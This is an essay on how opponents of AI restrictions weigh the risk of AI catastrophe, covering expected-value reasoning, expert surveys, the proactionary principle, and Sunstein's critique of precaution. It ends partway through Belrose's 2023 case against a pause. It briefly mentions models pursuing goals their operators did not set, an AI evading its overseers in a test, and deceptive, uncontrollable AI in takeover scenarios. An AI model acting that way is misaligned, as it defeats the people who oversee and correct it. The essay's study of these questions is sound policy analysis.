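# How optimists weigh the costs of being wrong about catastrophic AI risk

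## What does it mean to be wrong about AI risk, and in which directions?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence kills most or all people, or permanently takes control of the world away from them. Researchers, company heads and governments disagree both about how large that chance is and about what to do. Some want to slow or halt development of the most capable systems until someone can show they are safe. Others oppose such measures because they think a catastrophe is very unlikely or because they think the risk is worth taking. Here, "optimist" means anyone who opposes these measures, whatever their reason.

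The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a US opinion survey, summarises the public argument. Sceptics of regulation point to faster drug discovery and wider access to legal and medical expertise, and argue that premature rules would forfeit those gains and cede ground to China. Proponents answer that today's most capable models already pursue goals their operators did not set. An optimist who grants even a little of that answer has to explain why a small chance of everyone dying does not justify heavy precaution, when on its face it seems to.

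### The two errors

Suppose that society either restricts advanced AI or proceeds with it, and that the technology would turn out in one of two ways.

| | AI would have been safe enough | AI would have been catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| **Society restricts** | Overregulation error: people lose lives, health and income because the benefits come late or never | The restriction prevents the catastrophe, if it works |
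| **Society proceeds** | The benefits arrive early | Underregulation error: most or all people die, or lose control for good |

The table is simplified. Real policies range from a testing requirement to a worldwide ban, and no single body decides for the whole world. A society that restricts AI, as in the top row, may also never find out which column it was in. Nobody can identify the patient whom an undeveloped drug would have cured. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) write in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, "It is difficult to miss what we never had", though they count such losses as real harm.

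### Why a low probability does not settle the matter

The standard way to compare the rows is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In an invented example, if society proceeds, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone alive, about 8 billion people. If society restricts AI that was safe all along, 20 million people die whom earlier medical advances would have saved.

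Proceeding then carries an expected loss of 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million lives. A restriction that removes the whole danger carries an expected loss of 0.99 × 20 million, or 19.8 million lives. The expected loss from proceeding is about four times as large, even though the odds are 99 to 1 that the restriction was unnecessary.

This conclusion is sensitive to the assumed numbers, however. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, proceeding loses only 800,000 expected lives, far fewer than restricting. If the chance stays at 1% but delay would lose 100 million lives, restriction is again the worse choice. Restriction is also worse under both original figures if it removes only a fifth of the danger, because it then saves 16 million expected lives but loses 19.8 million.

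In symbols, let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if society proceeds, *L* the loss in a catastrophe, *C* the cost of restricting AI that would have been safe, and *r* the share of the danger that the restriction removes. Restriction has the better expected value when

*p* × *r* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

So we can't conclude anything from a low *p* without also saying something about the other three, as a comparison with aviation shows. Noetel (2026) reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94% of Australians expect AI to meet aviation safety standards, and likened the risk that expert forecasters see in AI to five Dreamliner crashes every day. With roughly 100,000 commercial flights a day, a passenger's chance of crashing on any one trip would be about 1 in 20,000. Nobody would fly at those odds, but the comparison leaves out *C*. Most passengers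 lose little if a flight is cancelled, whereas a patient with a fatal illness may sensibly accept an operation at much worse odds.

The size of *L* depends on the ethical question of whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist or will exist anyway. On the impersonal view, the loss of possible future lives also counts. The 8 billion in the calculation are people alive now, so *L* would be far higher on the impersonal view, and a probability that seemed tolerable might no longer seem tolerable.

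### How likely do experts think it is?

Individual estimates of *p* cover almost the entire range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and the best-known sceptic, at under 0.01%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of the danger, at over 95%. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes that figure and objects that no data support it. Surveys are a better guide to the typical estimate than lists of famous names, but each survey covers a different disaster.

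The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction). For its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists answered a question between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave separate answers for two scenarios for 2030, one in which slow progress has made AI only a capable assistant and one in which rapid progress has made it match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' overall figures and the median answer of four leading AI models to a similar question in September 2026.

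| Median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Much of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is therefore comes from disagreement about how fast it will advance. The experts' risk estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, and those for 2030 are about twelve times as high. The four models' estimates also varied, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050.

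The death threshold fits catastrophic AI risk only roughly. It includes a disaster that kills one person in ten and from which humanity recovers, but excludes a takeover that kills few people. Estimates depend heavily on the threshold. The same expert panel gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. This is compatible with the estimate of 0.3% by 2030 because "catastrophic" in the MIT study can mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

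In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40% of national security professionals saw at least a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2050.

Researchers who build AI have answered two large surveys that people often cite against each other. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. In one version of its question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who answered that version, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports medians of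 5% or 10% for every version. It also reports a median of 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, which counts against the suspicion that worried researchers were overrepresented in the sample.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk; malicious use, misuse and misinformation were each named much more often. On a separate question, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

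O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. AI Impacts counters that their survey had a response rate of 4%, against 15% for its own. (Their published rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire.) The two surveys' findings are compatible, because a researcher can put the probability of extinction at 5% and still worry more about forged videos before the next election. The 3% comes from a ranking of worries, so optimists misread it when they cite it as a low probability of catastrophe.

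A favourable view of AI's benefits also does not imply a wish to develop it at full speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That survey came two years after the one that produced the 87% figure and used a different sample, so the result may reflect a change of mind, a change of respondents, or neither.

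People also disagree about how much to trust such numbers. AI Impacts concedes that they are rough but argues that they are unavoidable: "Policy decisions are big bets on guesses about the future".

### Three ways to be an optimist

Optimists rely on different terms in the inequality. Some say *p* is negligible, some that *C* is large enough to justify a *p* of several percent, and some that *r* is close to zero.

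LeCun thinks the risk is negligible, and so does Dean Ball, an American policy writer. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball calls himself "skeptical of 'existential risk'" and opposes both pauses and bans. He argues that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, has gone better than many researchers would have expected a decade ago. He also argues that knowledge is scattered unevenly across the world and that companies will insist on keeping their data to themselves, which limits what any one system can know. He thinks the returns to intelligence are very high but "not infinitely high". Yet he accepts that an AI might design a weapon that could wipe out humanity, and he supports strong biosecurity protections partly for that reason. So even he favours precaution where he can see how a disaster could happen and a specific measure that would prevent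 it, though he opposes a general slowdown of AI.

People who put a percentage on the risk of catastrophe and accept it are easier to identify by what they do than by what they write. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Elon Musk's estimate as 10–30%, and Musk runs a company that builds frontier models. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, and Anthropic also continues to build these models. Amodei is not a clear example, though, because the industry's own leaders were by then asking for a slowdown.

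The attitude is also common among people with less at stake. In spring 2026, 57.5% of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Weeks later, the panel's median expert gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. The national security survey, supported by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, came closest to asking directly about acceptance. Respondents stated both the risk they saw and the risk they would tolerate for continued AI leadership, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit, while the other 39% saw a risk and found it tolerable.

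The claim that caution would not reduce the risk is compatible with any value of *p*, even a high one. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 attributed a version of this claim to his former colleagues, describing them as "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). He said they believe that no rival will act as responsibly, so the safest course is to win. This is a critic's paraphrase, and they might put it differently. The sceptics of regulation in the AI Policy Institute's summary make a similar point about countries when they warn of ceding ground to China. A reader of Ball's newsletter goes further and calls eliminating the risk "basically impossible", arguing that controlling AI amounts to controlling information.

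Many people accept the premise about rivals but not the conclusion. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, grants that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, conclude that governments should develop the tools to slow everyone together. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks this could be harder than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Still, *r* depends on who slows down. It may be near zero for one company's pause and much higher for an agreement that binds all of them.

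### Weak and strong precaution

These calculations assume that someone can give a usable estimate of *p*. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for cases in which nobody can. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar distinguish ordinary prevention, which relies on estimates of likelihood, cost and benefit, from precaution, which may require action against a threat that is still conjecture.

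The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty ..." to postpone cost-effective measures. A government that followed this rule could not cite scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, but it could still decline to restrict AI because the restriction would cost too much or achieve too little. Most optimists can accept this version, and Ball's support for biosecurity is consistent with it.

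The strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. The conference statement calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not established scientifically". It does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, has no clause about cost, and places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar read strong versions like this as holding that the mere possibility of severe damage is enough reason to act, usually by prohibition, whatever the cost or likelihood. They place moderate versions, which are common in legal texts, between the weak and strong ones. Moderate versions treat possible severe and irreversible harm as a reason to take precautions but do not require them.

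For AI, the strong version would mean that developers must prove their systems safe before they build or release them. An estimate of 0.01% would not meet that standard because it is not a proof, and the deaths that a delay might cause would not enter the decision. The optimist's two most common arguments, that *p* is small and that *C* is large, would therefore not count. In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), the philosopher Max More attacks the Wingspread wording on this point and proposes a rival rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction.

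## What does the proactionary principle say?

More developed his rule at the Extropy Institute, which he chaired. The institute promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. In 2004 it held the Vital Progress Summit, where the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey and others criticised the precautionary principle and looked for something to replace it. More based the first draft of *The Proactionary Principle* largely on their discussions.

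That draft had seven components. Version 1.2 of *The Proactionary Principle*, dated 29 July 2005, lists ten: freedom to innovate, objectivity, comprehensiveness, openness, simplicity, triage, symmetrical treatment, proportionality, prioritization and renewal. Most supporters of precaution would accept some of these, such as More's calls for disinterested experts, a process open to everyone affected, and a set date for reviewing each decision. The disagreement is about the other components, and it starts with More's objections to precaution.

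### Six charges against precaution

More makes six charges against the precautionary principle:

1. Its supporters assume the worst about a new technology, but assume that holding back will have no disastrous consequences.
2. It draws money and attention away from established dangers, especially natural ones such as infection and famine.
3. Its supporters treat restrictions as harmless. More replies that health rises with living standards, so rules that hamper the economy also make people sicker.
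4. It ignores the benefits of technology and favours nature over humanity. People fear synthetic chemicals, for example, although almost all the dangerous chemicals they encounter are natural.
5. It makes innovators prove safety after activists have already painted them as reckless.
6. It conflicts with common law, which makes people pay for the injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. More compares precaution to a preliminary injunction that no court has reviewed.

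In *Perils, Part 6* (2010), More added that precaution is "ultra-conservative" in the literal sense that it preserves the existing order. He thought this explained why some large businesses support it alongside environmentalists.

More makes these charges against every version of the precautionary principle, but they fit the strong version much better than the weak one. He quotes the Rio Declaration's reference to "cost-effective measures". A government can't tell whether a measure is cost-effective without counting what it costs, so the third charge mostly fails against that wording. (The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the same point about the dangers of caution to argue that the principle is incoherent.) More also argues that precaution would have deprived the world of chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. He is probably right that a strict rule would have delayed them, but none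 of them posed a risk of killing everyone.

### What the clauses imply for a 2% risk

Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI kills everyone by 2050. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 160 million lives. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave the same 2% figure for a smaller disaster, the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

More's first component assigns the burden of proof to "those who propose restrictive measures", but he doesn't say how much they have to prove. If they must show that AI will probably kill everyone, a 2% chance wouldn't be enough, and neither would 40%. If they only have to show that the estimate is sound and that their measure would do more good than harm, they might succeed. Even then they would be relying on expert judgement, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

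More's triage clause gives "known and proven threats" to health and the environment precedence over "hypothetical risks". Of all the clauses, it is the least favorable to people worried about AI. Malaria is a known threat and an AI takeover is not, so malaria comes first whether the chance of a takeover is 2% or 20%. But nobody can prove a risk of extinction by pointing to an earlier case. A defender of More could reply that experiments can provide evidence without a catastrophe, for instance if an AI system evades its overseers in a test. That seems reasonable, but the clause has no category between "proven" and "hypothetical" for such evidence.

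**Symmetrical treatment.** More asks decision makers to "treat technological risks on the same basis as natural risks". He was thinking of people who fear pesticides more than famine, but the clause can also support caution. If astronomers found an asteroid with a 2% chance of killing everyone by 2050, governments would be unlikely to wait for proof of an impact. The clause suggests taking a 2% risk from AI just as seriously. The comparison is incomplete because an asteroid brings no benefits, and More wants the benefits of technology counted in full. Disease and ageing are also natural risks, and AI might reduce them. The clause therefore doesn't settle whether to restrict AI, but it rules out dismissing the danger because it is man-made or dismissing ageing because it is natural.

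**Proportionality.** More would consider restrictions only when a harm has "both significant probability and severity". Extinction is severe, but whether a 2% chance is significant depends on what is at stake. Most people would ignore a 2% chance of rain but refuse a headache pill with a 2% chance of killing them. He then discounts the harm by how feasible it is to adapt to it, which makes no difference here because people can't adapt to extinction.

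Finally, he requires any restriction to be proportionate to "the extent of the probable effects". If "probable" means more likely than not, a 2% risk has no probable effects and justifies no restriction. If it means weighted by probability, the same risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths, enough to justify a very expensive restriction. The second reading fits More's text better, since his opening summary favours measures "proportionate to the probability and magnitude of impacts".

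**Prioritization.** This component lists criteria for choosing among protective measures. In it, More ranks risks to human life above risks to other species, which favours action on AI. He also ranks immediate threats above distant ones, which counts against such action. His last criterion is to choose the measure with the highest expected value, by favouring action on more certain threats and ranking irreversible or lasting harms above temporary ones.

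These instructions can conflict. For example, a government might be able to afford to eliminate either the 2% AI risk or a disease that is certain to kill 10 million people by 2050. Eliminating the AI risk saves sixteen times as many expected lives. It also prevents the more irreversible outcome, since humanity would survive the disease. But the disease is the more certain threat. Expected value already accounts for certainty, so giving certain threats extra priority counts probability twice. In this example, that could lead the government to choose the option that saves fewer expected lives.

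The principle's components conflict in the same way. More discounts hypothetical threats in his triage clause but gives irreversible impacts priority in the prioritization clause, and a catastrophe from AI is both hypothetical and irreversible. Both instructions appear in the 2004 draft, and in the November 2005 revision of *The Proactionary Principle* More moved them into the same list, still without saying which takes precedence. An optimist can therefore cite the principle to oppose restrictions on AI, and a critic can cite it to support them.

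### Kelly and Fuller: testing in use and insuring the risk-takers

In *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly reduced More's ten components to five: anticipate problems, test continuously, rank the risks, compensate for harm quickly, and redirect technologies instead of banning them. His main argument is that early tests can't find the harms that appear only with widespread use. Testers of the first cars worried about exploding engines and failing brakes, but the larger harms, such as pollution, traffic deaths and long commutes, appeared only once cars were everywhere. Kelly concludes that people can only assess a technology properly by using it, and that the right response to a new idea is "to immediately try it out".

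Kelly keeps More's preference for proven over hypothetical threats but drops the priority for irreversible ones. This resolves the tension in More's text by removing the clause most helpful to a critic of AI. Yet his car example is awkward for an optimist. If the worst effects of a technology appear only when it is widespread, and one of those effects could be human extinction, people would discover it when they could do least about it. Kelly does want forecasters to imagine "as many horrors as glories" beforehand. He also doubts that bans work, because the technology tends to move to another country or another use. This is a claim about *r*, the share of the danger that a restriction removes, and it could be true even if the danger is large.

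More and Kelly both leave most risk-taking to private innovators. The sociologist Steve Fuller gave the state a much larger role, first in articles published in 2012 and then with Veronika Lipinska in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), which makes the principle a foundation for transhumanism. In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) describe Fuller's earlier proposal as a proactionary welfare state. It would reward citizens for taking risks and protect them when those risks went badly, and public control would keep corporate profit from determining which risks people took. Fuller expected the divide between precaution and proaction to replace the one between left and right as the main political divide of the century.

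Fuller's welfare state addresses a common complaint about More's principle, that innovators collect the gains while bystanders suffer the losses. The state could compensate people for losses such as a failed medical experiment or a lost job, but it could not compensate anyone if AI had destroyed it and its citizens.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, offers the version most directly relevant to AI law. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he treats More's principle and "permissionless innovation" as two names for the idea that the law should let people experiment with new technologies by default. Regulators would deal with problems mainly after they appear, through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. Thierer argues that rules written in advance also miss harms nobody foresaw, and that governments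 rarely fix those rules. He cites a 2017 finding by the consultancy Deloitte that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated, whereas More's tenth component calls for regular review.

Thierer makes an exception for grave threats. In 2022 he reserved the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thought autonomous weapons met this test, and accepted the precautionary principle as the right default for them. He thought some police profiling software might also meet the test, but that most AI fell far short of it.

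He restated the exception in R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, when 820 AI bills were pending in the United States. This time he said the harm had to be "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic".

The change from "or" to "and" appears to exclude a 2% risk of extinction. Such a risk seems to qualify under the first wording because it is irreversible and catastrophic, but it fails under the second because 2% is not highly probable. Thierer was speaking in an interview and may not have meant to tighten the test, but the stricter version matches his position on frontier AI. He calls attempts to limit computing power a "war on computation", denies that a more powerful system is necessarily more dangerous, and fears that precaution would all but destroy the AI industry, as he thinks it has the nuclear power industry.

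A test that requires high probability is hard to defend when the risk is extinction. By the calculation above, a 2% chance of losing everyone is as bad as certainly losing 160 million people, and Thierer would presumably accept strong precautions against a certain loss of that size. He could fairly answer that the 2% is itself a guess. In the 2022 essay he insists that critics prove a risk with methods that weigh costs against benefits, instead of merely supposing that it exists. This justifies demanding better evidence for the estimate, but it doesn't justify ignoring a well-supported estimate because it is low.

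### What More says about AI

More has applied his principle to AI, and he is less hostile to safety measures than his 2005 rhetoric might suggest. In *The rise of AI*, a long response to More's essay *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*, the futurist David Wood (2023) accused him of offering only two options, to stop AI out of fear or to hurry towards its benefits. Wood compared humanity to travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river. Besides turning back or plunging in, they can look for a safer crossing or build a bridge. Wood called this third option responsible development.

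More replied in the comments that he had never recommended haste without safety measures, and that several of his proposals would slow AI down compared with doing nothing. He wants to hold AI companies liable, he wrote, whereas someone who only wanted speed would exempt them. He does oppose regulation by a central agency such as a "Department of AI". More has the stronger argument about haste, because a presumption in favour of innovation is compatible with many precautions. The remaining disagreement is about which precautions are strong enough.

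Wood also objected to More's arithmetic. More had borrowed a list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, among them that the AI is uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. If all eight have to hold, the probability of catastrophe is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the ones before. That is about 0.4% if each is 50%, but 43% if each is 90%. Wood argued that AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, including through hacking, design flaws and unforeseen interactions between systems, and that the probabilities of separate routes add up. Four independent routes at 0.5% each give a total of almost 2%.

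Estimating the risk requires multiplying the probabilities of the steps along each route, then adding the results across routes, with an adjustment for any overlap. More admitted that he had been "uneasy about the multiplicative approach" and said he had ended up listing obstacles to an AI disaster instead. He still thought such a list mostly appropriate for the specific scenario of AI doom, but he accepted addition for the full range of AI risks. This is a smaller concession than it seems, because Wood's separate routes were themselves routes to catastrophe.

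Wood and More disagree most deeply about the difference between "harm" and "ruin". Wood would let people make local mistakes and learn from them, but wants different rules where a failure could be global. More answered that regulators don't behave as such proposals require, because agencies have their own incentives and industries capture them. He considers the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission a typical example, and prefers liability, insurance and product recalls. He had warned in 2006 that global regulation could impose the most restrictive policies on everyone.

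Liability gives a company a reason to prevent any accident it expects to pay for. It gives much less reason to prevent one that would cost more than the company owns, and none to prevent one after which nobody could sue. Lawsuits over smaller accidents might still come early enough to make companies careful, so More's tools could help prevent a catastrophe, but they are weakest in the case Wood was asking about.

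More still emphasises what the world would lose without advanced AI. In an online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others on 9 January 2026, he argued that everyone alive is already dying of ageing and that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most mental work, could help prevent this. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a sympathetic account by a self-described transhumanist, also reports that Yudkowsky's opponents favoured several layers of imperfect safeguards over his demand for perfect safety.

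Max More, however, doubts that large language models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future, and he expects regulation and culture to slow adoption, according to Prisco's *A conversation with Max More*. If he is right, current AI is less dangerous than Yudkowsky thinks, but delaying it would also cause fewer deaths than if a cure for ageing were close. An AI that could cure ageing soon would have to be far more capable, and so would probably be more dangerous.

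Wood has since suggested a way to weaken the argument from ageing. In a February 2026 post, he proposed reducing the risk from AI by funding experiments to rejuvenate middle-aged mice. If medicine can slow ageing without superintelligence, people have less reason to rush towards it. Wood has an interest in this conclusion because he is the executive director of the foundation that runs the experiments, but someone without that interest could also accept the reasoning.

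### Can a principle decide the question?

Holbrook and Briggle doubt that a government can use either principle to decide what to do. They think More makes the two look like opposites by caricaturing precaution, and that someone could as easily caricature proaction as a reckless free-for-all. Hardly anyone wants to ban all industry or to release unknown chemicals without a test. Serious supporters of both principles want some evidence before acting, but disagree about how much. Holbrook and Briggle point out that More's own phrase "significant probability and severity" allows plenty of restrictions.

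Holbrook and Briggle offer a cynical and a hopeful account of how people use the precautionary and proactionary principles. On the cynical account, people choose the principle that suits a decision they have already made. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is precautionary about fracking, for example, but proactionary about solar and wind power. On the hopeful account, the principles help people state the values behind their disagreement. Holbrook and Briggle want people to ask who bears the "burden of risk" rather than who bears the burden of proof. This means asking who has to reduce the uncertainty, who will suffer which harms if things go wrong, and who must limit the damage.

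The 2% example supports much of this. More's clauses can't be applied until someone decides what counts as significant, hypothetical or proven, and people who disagree about AI will decide differently. But Holbrook and Briggle underrate the importance of defaults, which Thierer emphasizes. They recommend settling each case by discussion among supporters and opponents of the technology. During that discussion, the default rule determines whether companies may train more powerful systems.

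## Does precaution defeat itself when caution carries risks too?

A default rule that forbids anything potentially harmful also forbids its own enforcement if enforcing it could cause harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and developed it in the book *Laws of Fear* (2005). Sunstein thinks the strong version of precaution can't lead to any decision because it forbids every option, whereas More thinks precaution leads to bad decisions.

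His argument runs as follows:

1. The strong principle requires regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however expensive the regulation. (Sunstein allows its supporters a minimal test of scientific plausibility, so one person's wild claim is not enough.)
2. Regulation can also endanger people. If officials take longer to approve a drug, they protect some patients from side effects but leave others without treatment.
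3. Doing nothing can endanger people too, and so can a compromise.
4. In most serious disputes, therefore, every option poses a possible risk of serious harm.
5. The principle forbids every option, including the regulation it requires.

Officials still have to choose something, and the principle can't tell them what.

Sunstein uses psychology to explain why so many people find the principle helpful anyway. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, assume nature is benign, and judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example. They also focus on the worst outcome without asking how likely it is, and overlook the side effects of regulation. These habits lead people to miss some of the risks, so the principle seems to favour one option.

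These mental habits can lead people towards or away from caution about AI. Loss aversion might make them cling to the world they know and undervalue cures they have never seen. But nobody can recall an AI extinction, so people who judge by remembered examples would underrate the risk. Sunstein writes that even a 1-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves "extremely serious attention", although the expected loss is one life. A 2% chance of losing 8 billion people has an expected loss of 160 million lives.

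### The Hawaii bill

Sunstein stated the strong precautionary principle in order to reject it. In 2024, Hawaii legislators considered an AI bill with nearly the same wording. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes the clause, which would have required the state to regulate any activity that carries a "substantial possible risk" of harming people or the environment, "even if the supporting evidence is speculative". Sunstein's definition also contains the second phrase, but the drafters added "substantial" and left out his words about high economic costs. They also wanted developers to give "affirmative proof of safety", and proposed a state office to decide whether and when consumers could have new AI tools.

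Suppose a company offers the office a tool for reading chest scans but can't prove it is safe. If the office approves the tool, some patients may get a wrong diagnosis. If it refuses, others may get a late diagnosis or none. If the office applied the clause to its own decisions, it could neither approve nor refuse the tool.

In practice it would refuse. The clause puts the burden of proof on people "who want to undertake an innovation", and a refusal, which is not an innovation, needs no proof. Supporters of strong precaution can escape Sunstein's contradiction by applying the rule only to new activities, but then they need a reason to count the patients the tool would harm and ignore those it would save. The drafters did ask the state to balance innovation against safety, but this is hard to reconcile with a demand for proof.

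Reason overstates its case when it says the principle requires proof that a product will "never ever cause anyone anywhere harm", since the bill concerned substantial risks. Its better argument comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who pointed out in 1988 that existing hazards keep hurting people if it becomes too expensive to try anything new. The bill was also a poor defence against catastrophe, because a Hawaiian office could keep a diagnostic tool out of clinics in Honolulu but couldn't stop a company in California from training a dangerous model. Residents would have borne much of *C*, the cost of restriction, for a very small *r*, the share of the danger removed.

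### Which kinds of precaution survive?

Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle. He calls them a truism, but a useful one, because nearly a fifth of Americans in a 1998 poll opposed any costly step against global warming until scientists were sure it was a problem. He suggests that governments match their response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify a duty to disclose the risk, and even stronger evidence might justify controls.

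He also borrows a list of four precautionary principles from another legal scholar, Richard Stewart. When applied to AI, some of them withstand the objection much better than others.

| Stewart's version | What it could mean for AI | Does the objection defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Governments may regulate AI before anyone proves it dangerous | No, because it forbids nothing |
| Margin of safety | Developers stay well below the level of capability at which tests have found danger | Only if the margin causes comparable harm |
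| Best available technology | Developers use the best security and monitoring available, unless they show there is no appreciable risk | Rarely, because most projects can continue |
| Prohibitory | Nobody trains advanced AI until developers show there is no appreciable risk | Yes, if the ban carries an appreciable risk too |

The philosopher Daniel Steel answered this objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) by requiring precautions to be proportional, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle can't justify a precaution it would also forbid. Efficiency means that officials should prefer the less burdensome of the precautions that pass the consistency test. Officials must therefore decide how severe a harm and how strong the evidence must be to justify a precaution, then hold the precaution to the same standard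 as the technology.

If officials take precautions against any danger with a scientifically plausible route to extinction, they could still require six months of testing for AI models, because it is hard to see how testing could kill everyone. They might have to reject a worldwide ban enforced by airstrikes, because an airstrike could start a nuclear war. Officials could then demand stronger evidence of danger, and accept the ban if only the danger from AI met that higher standard. Steel's version therefore avoids paralysis, but officials can't use it without comparing the evidence for each danger.

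In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. He also discusses irreversibility separately, and wants margins of safety that account for all the relevant risks. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls avoiding the worst case a terrible idea for regulation in general, but an attractive one under certain conditions.

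Sunstein has since applied this thinking to AI. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, he considers situations where people can describe the possible outcomes but not how likely they are, and suggests that AI may be one of them. He warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health and wealth, and he thinks complete uncertainty is rare. But when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, for AI as for pandemics, while accepting that some may prove unnecessary.

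This is awkward for optimists who cite Sunstein against precaution. If they dismiss every estimate of AI risk as guesswork, he would accept strong protection under those conditions. If they trust the estimates, they have to compare expected losses, and a risk of a few percent is too large to ignore.

### Target risks and countervailing risks

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener supplied the standard vocabulary for such comparisons in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). The target risk is the one a policy's supporters want to reduce. A countervailing risk is one the policy creates or increases. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar mention that banning pesticides in developing countries may help malaria spread. In that case, the target risk is harm from the chemicals, and the countervailing risk is malaria.

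Graham and Wiener also ask whether the countervailing risk is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. If it matches on both counts, they call it a risk offset. If it is a different danger to the same people, they call it a risk substitution. Opponents of a pause in developing more powerful AI systems think it could make an AI takeover more likely (an offset), or could lead to war or dictatorship (substitutions).

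### Belrose's 2023 case against a pause

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. That September the AI researcher Nora Belrose replied to such proposals in *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay for an online debate. She argued that a pause would increase the risk of catastrophe by weakening safety research, making later progress more sudden, and moving work underground or to countries with looser rules.

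On research, Belrose argued that nobody gets a complex system right the first time. Engineers need to watch it fail, correct it and try again, and during a pause they could do this only with models no stronger than GPT-4. As evidence, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. In her view, their theories from that period were at best of little use, and some were misleading.

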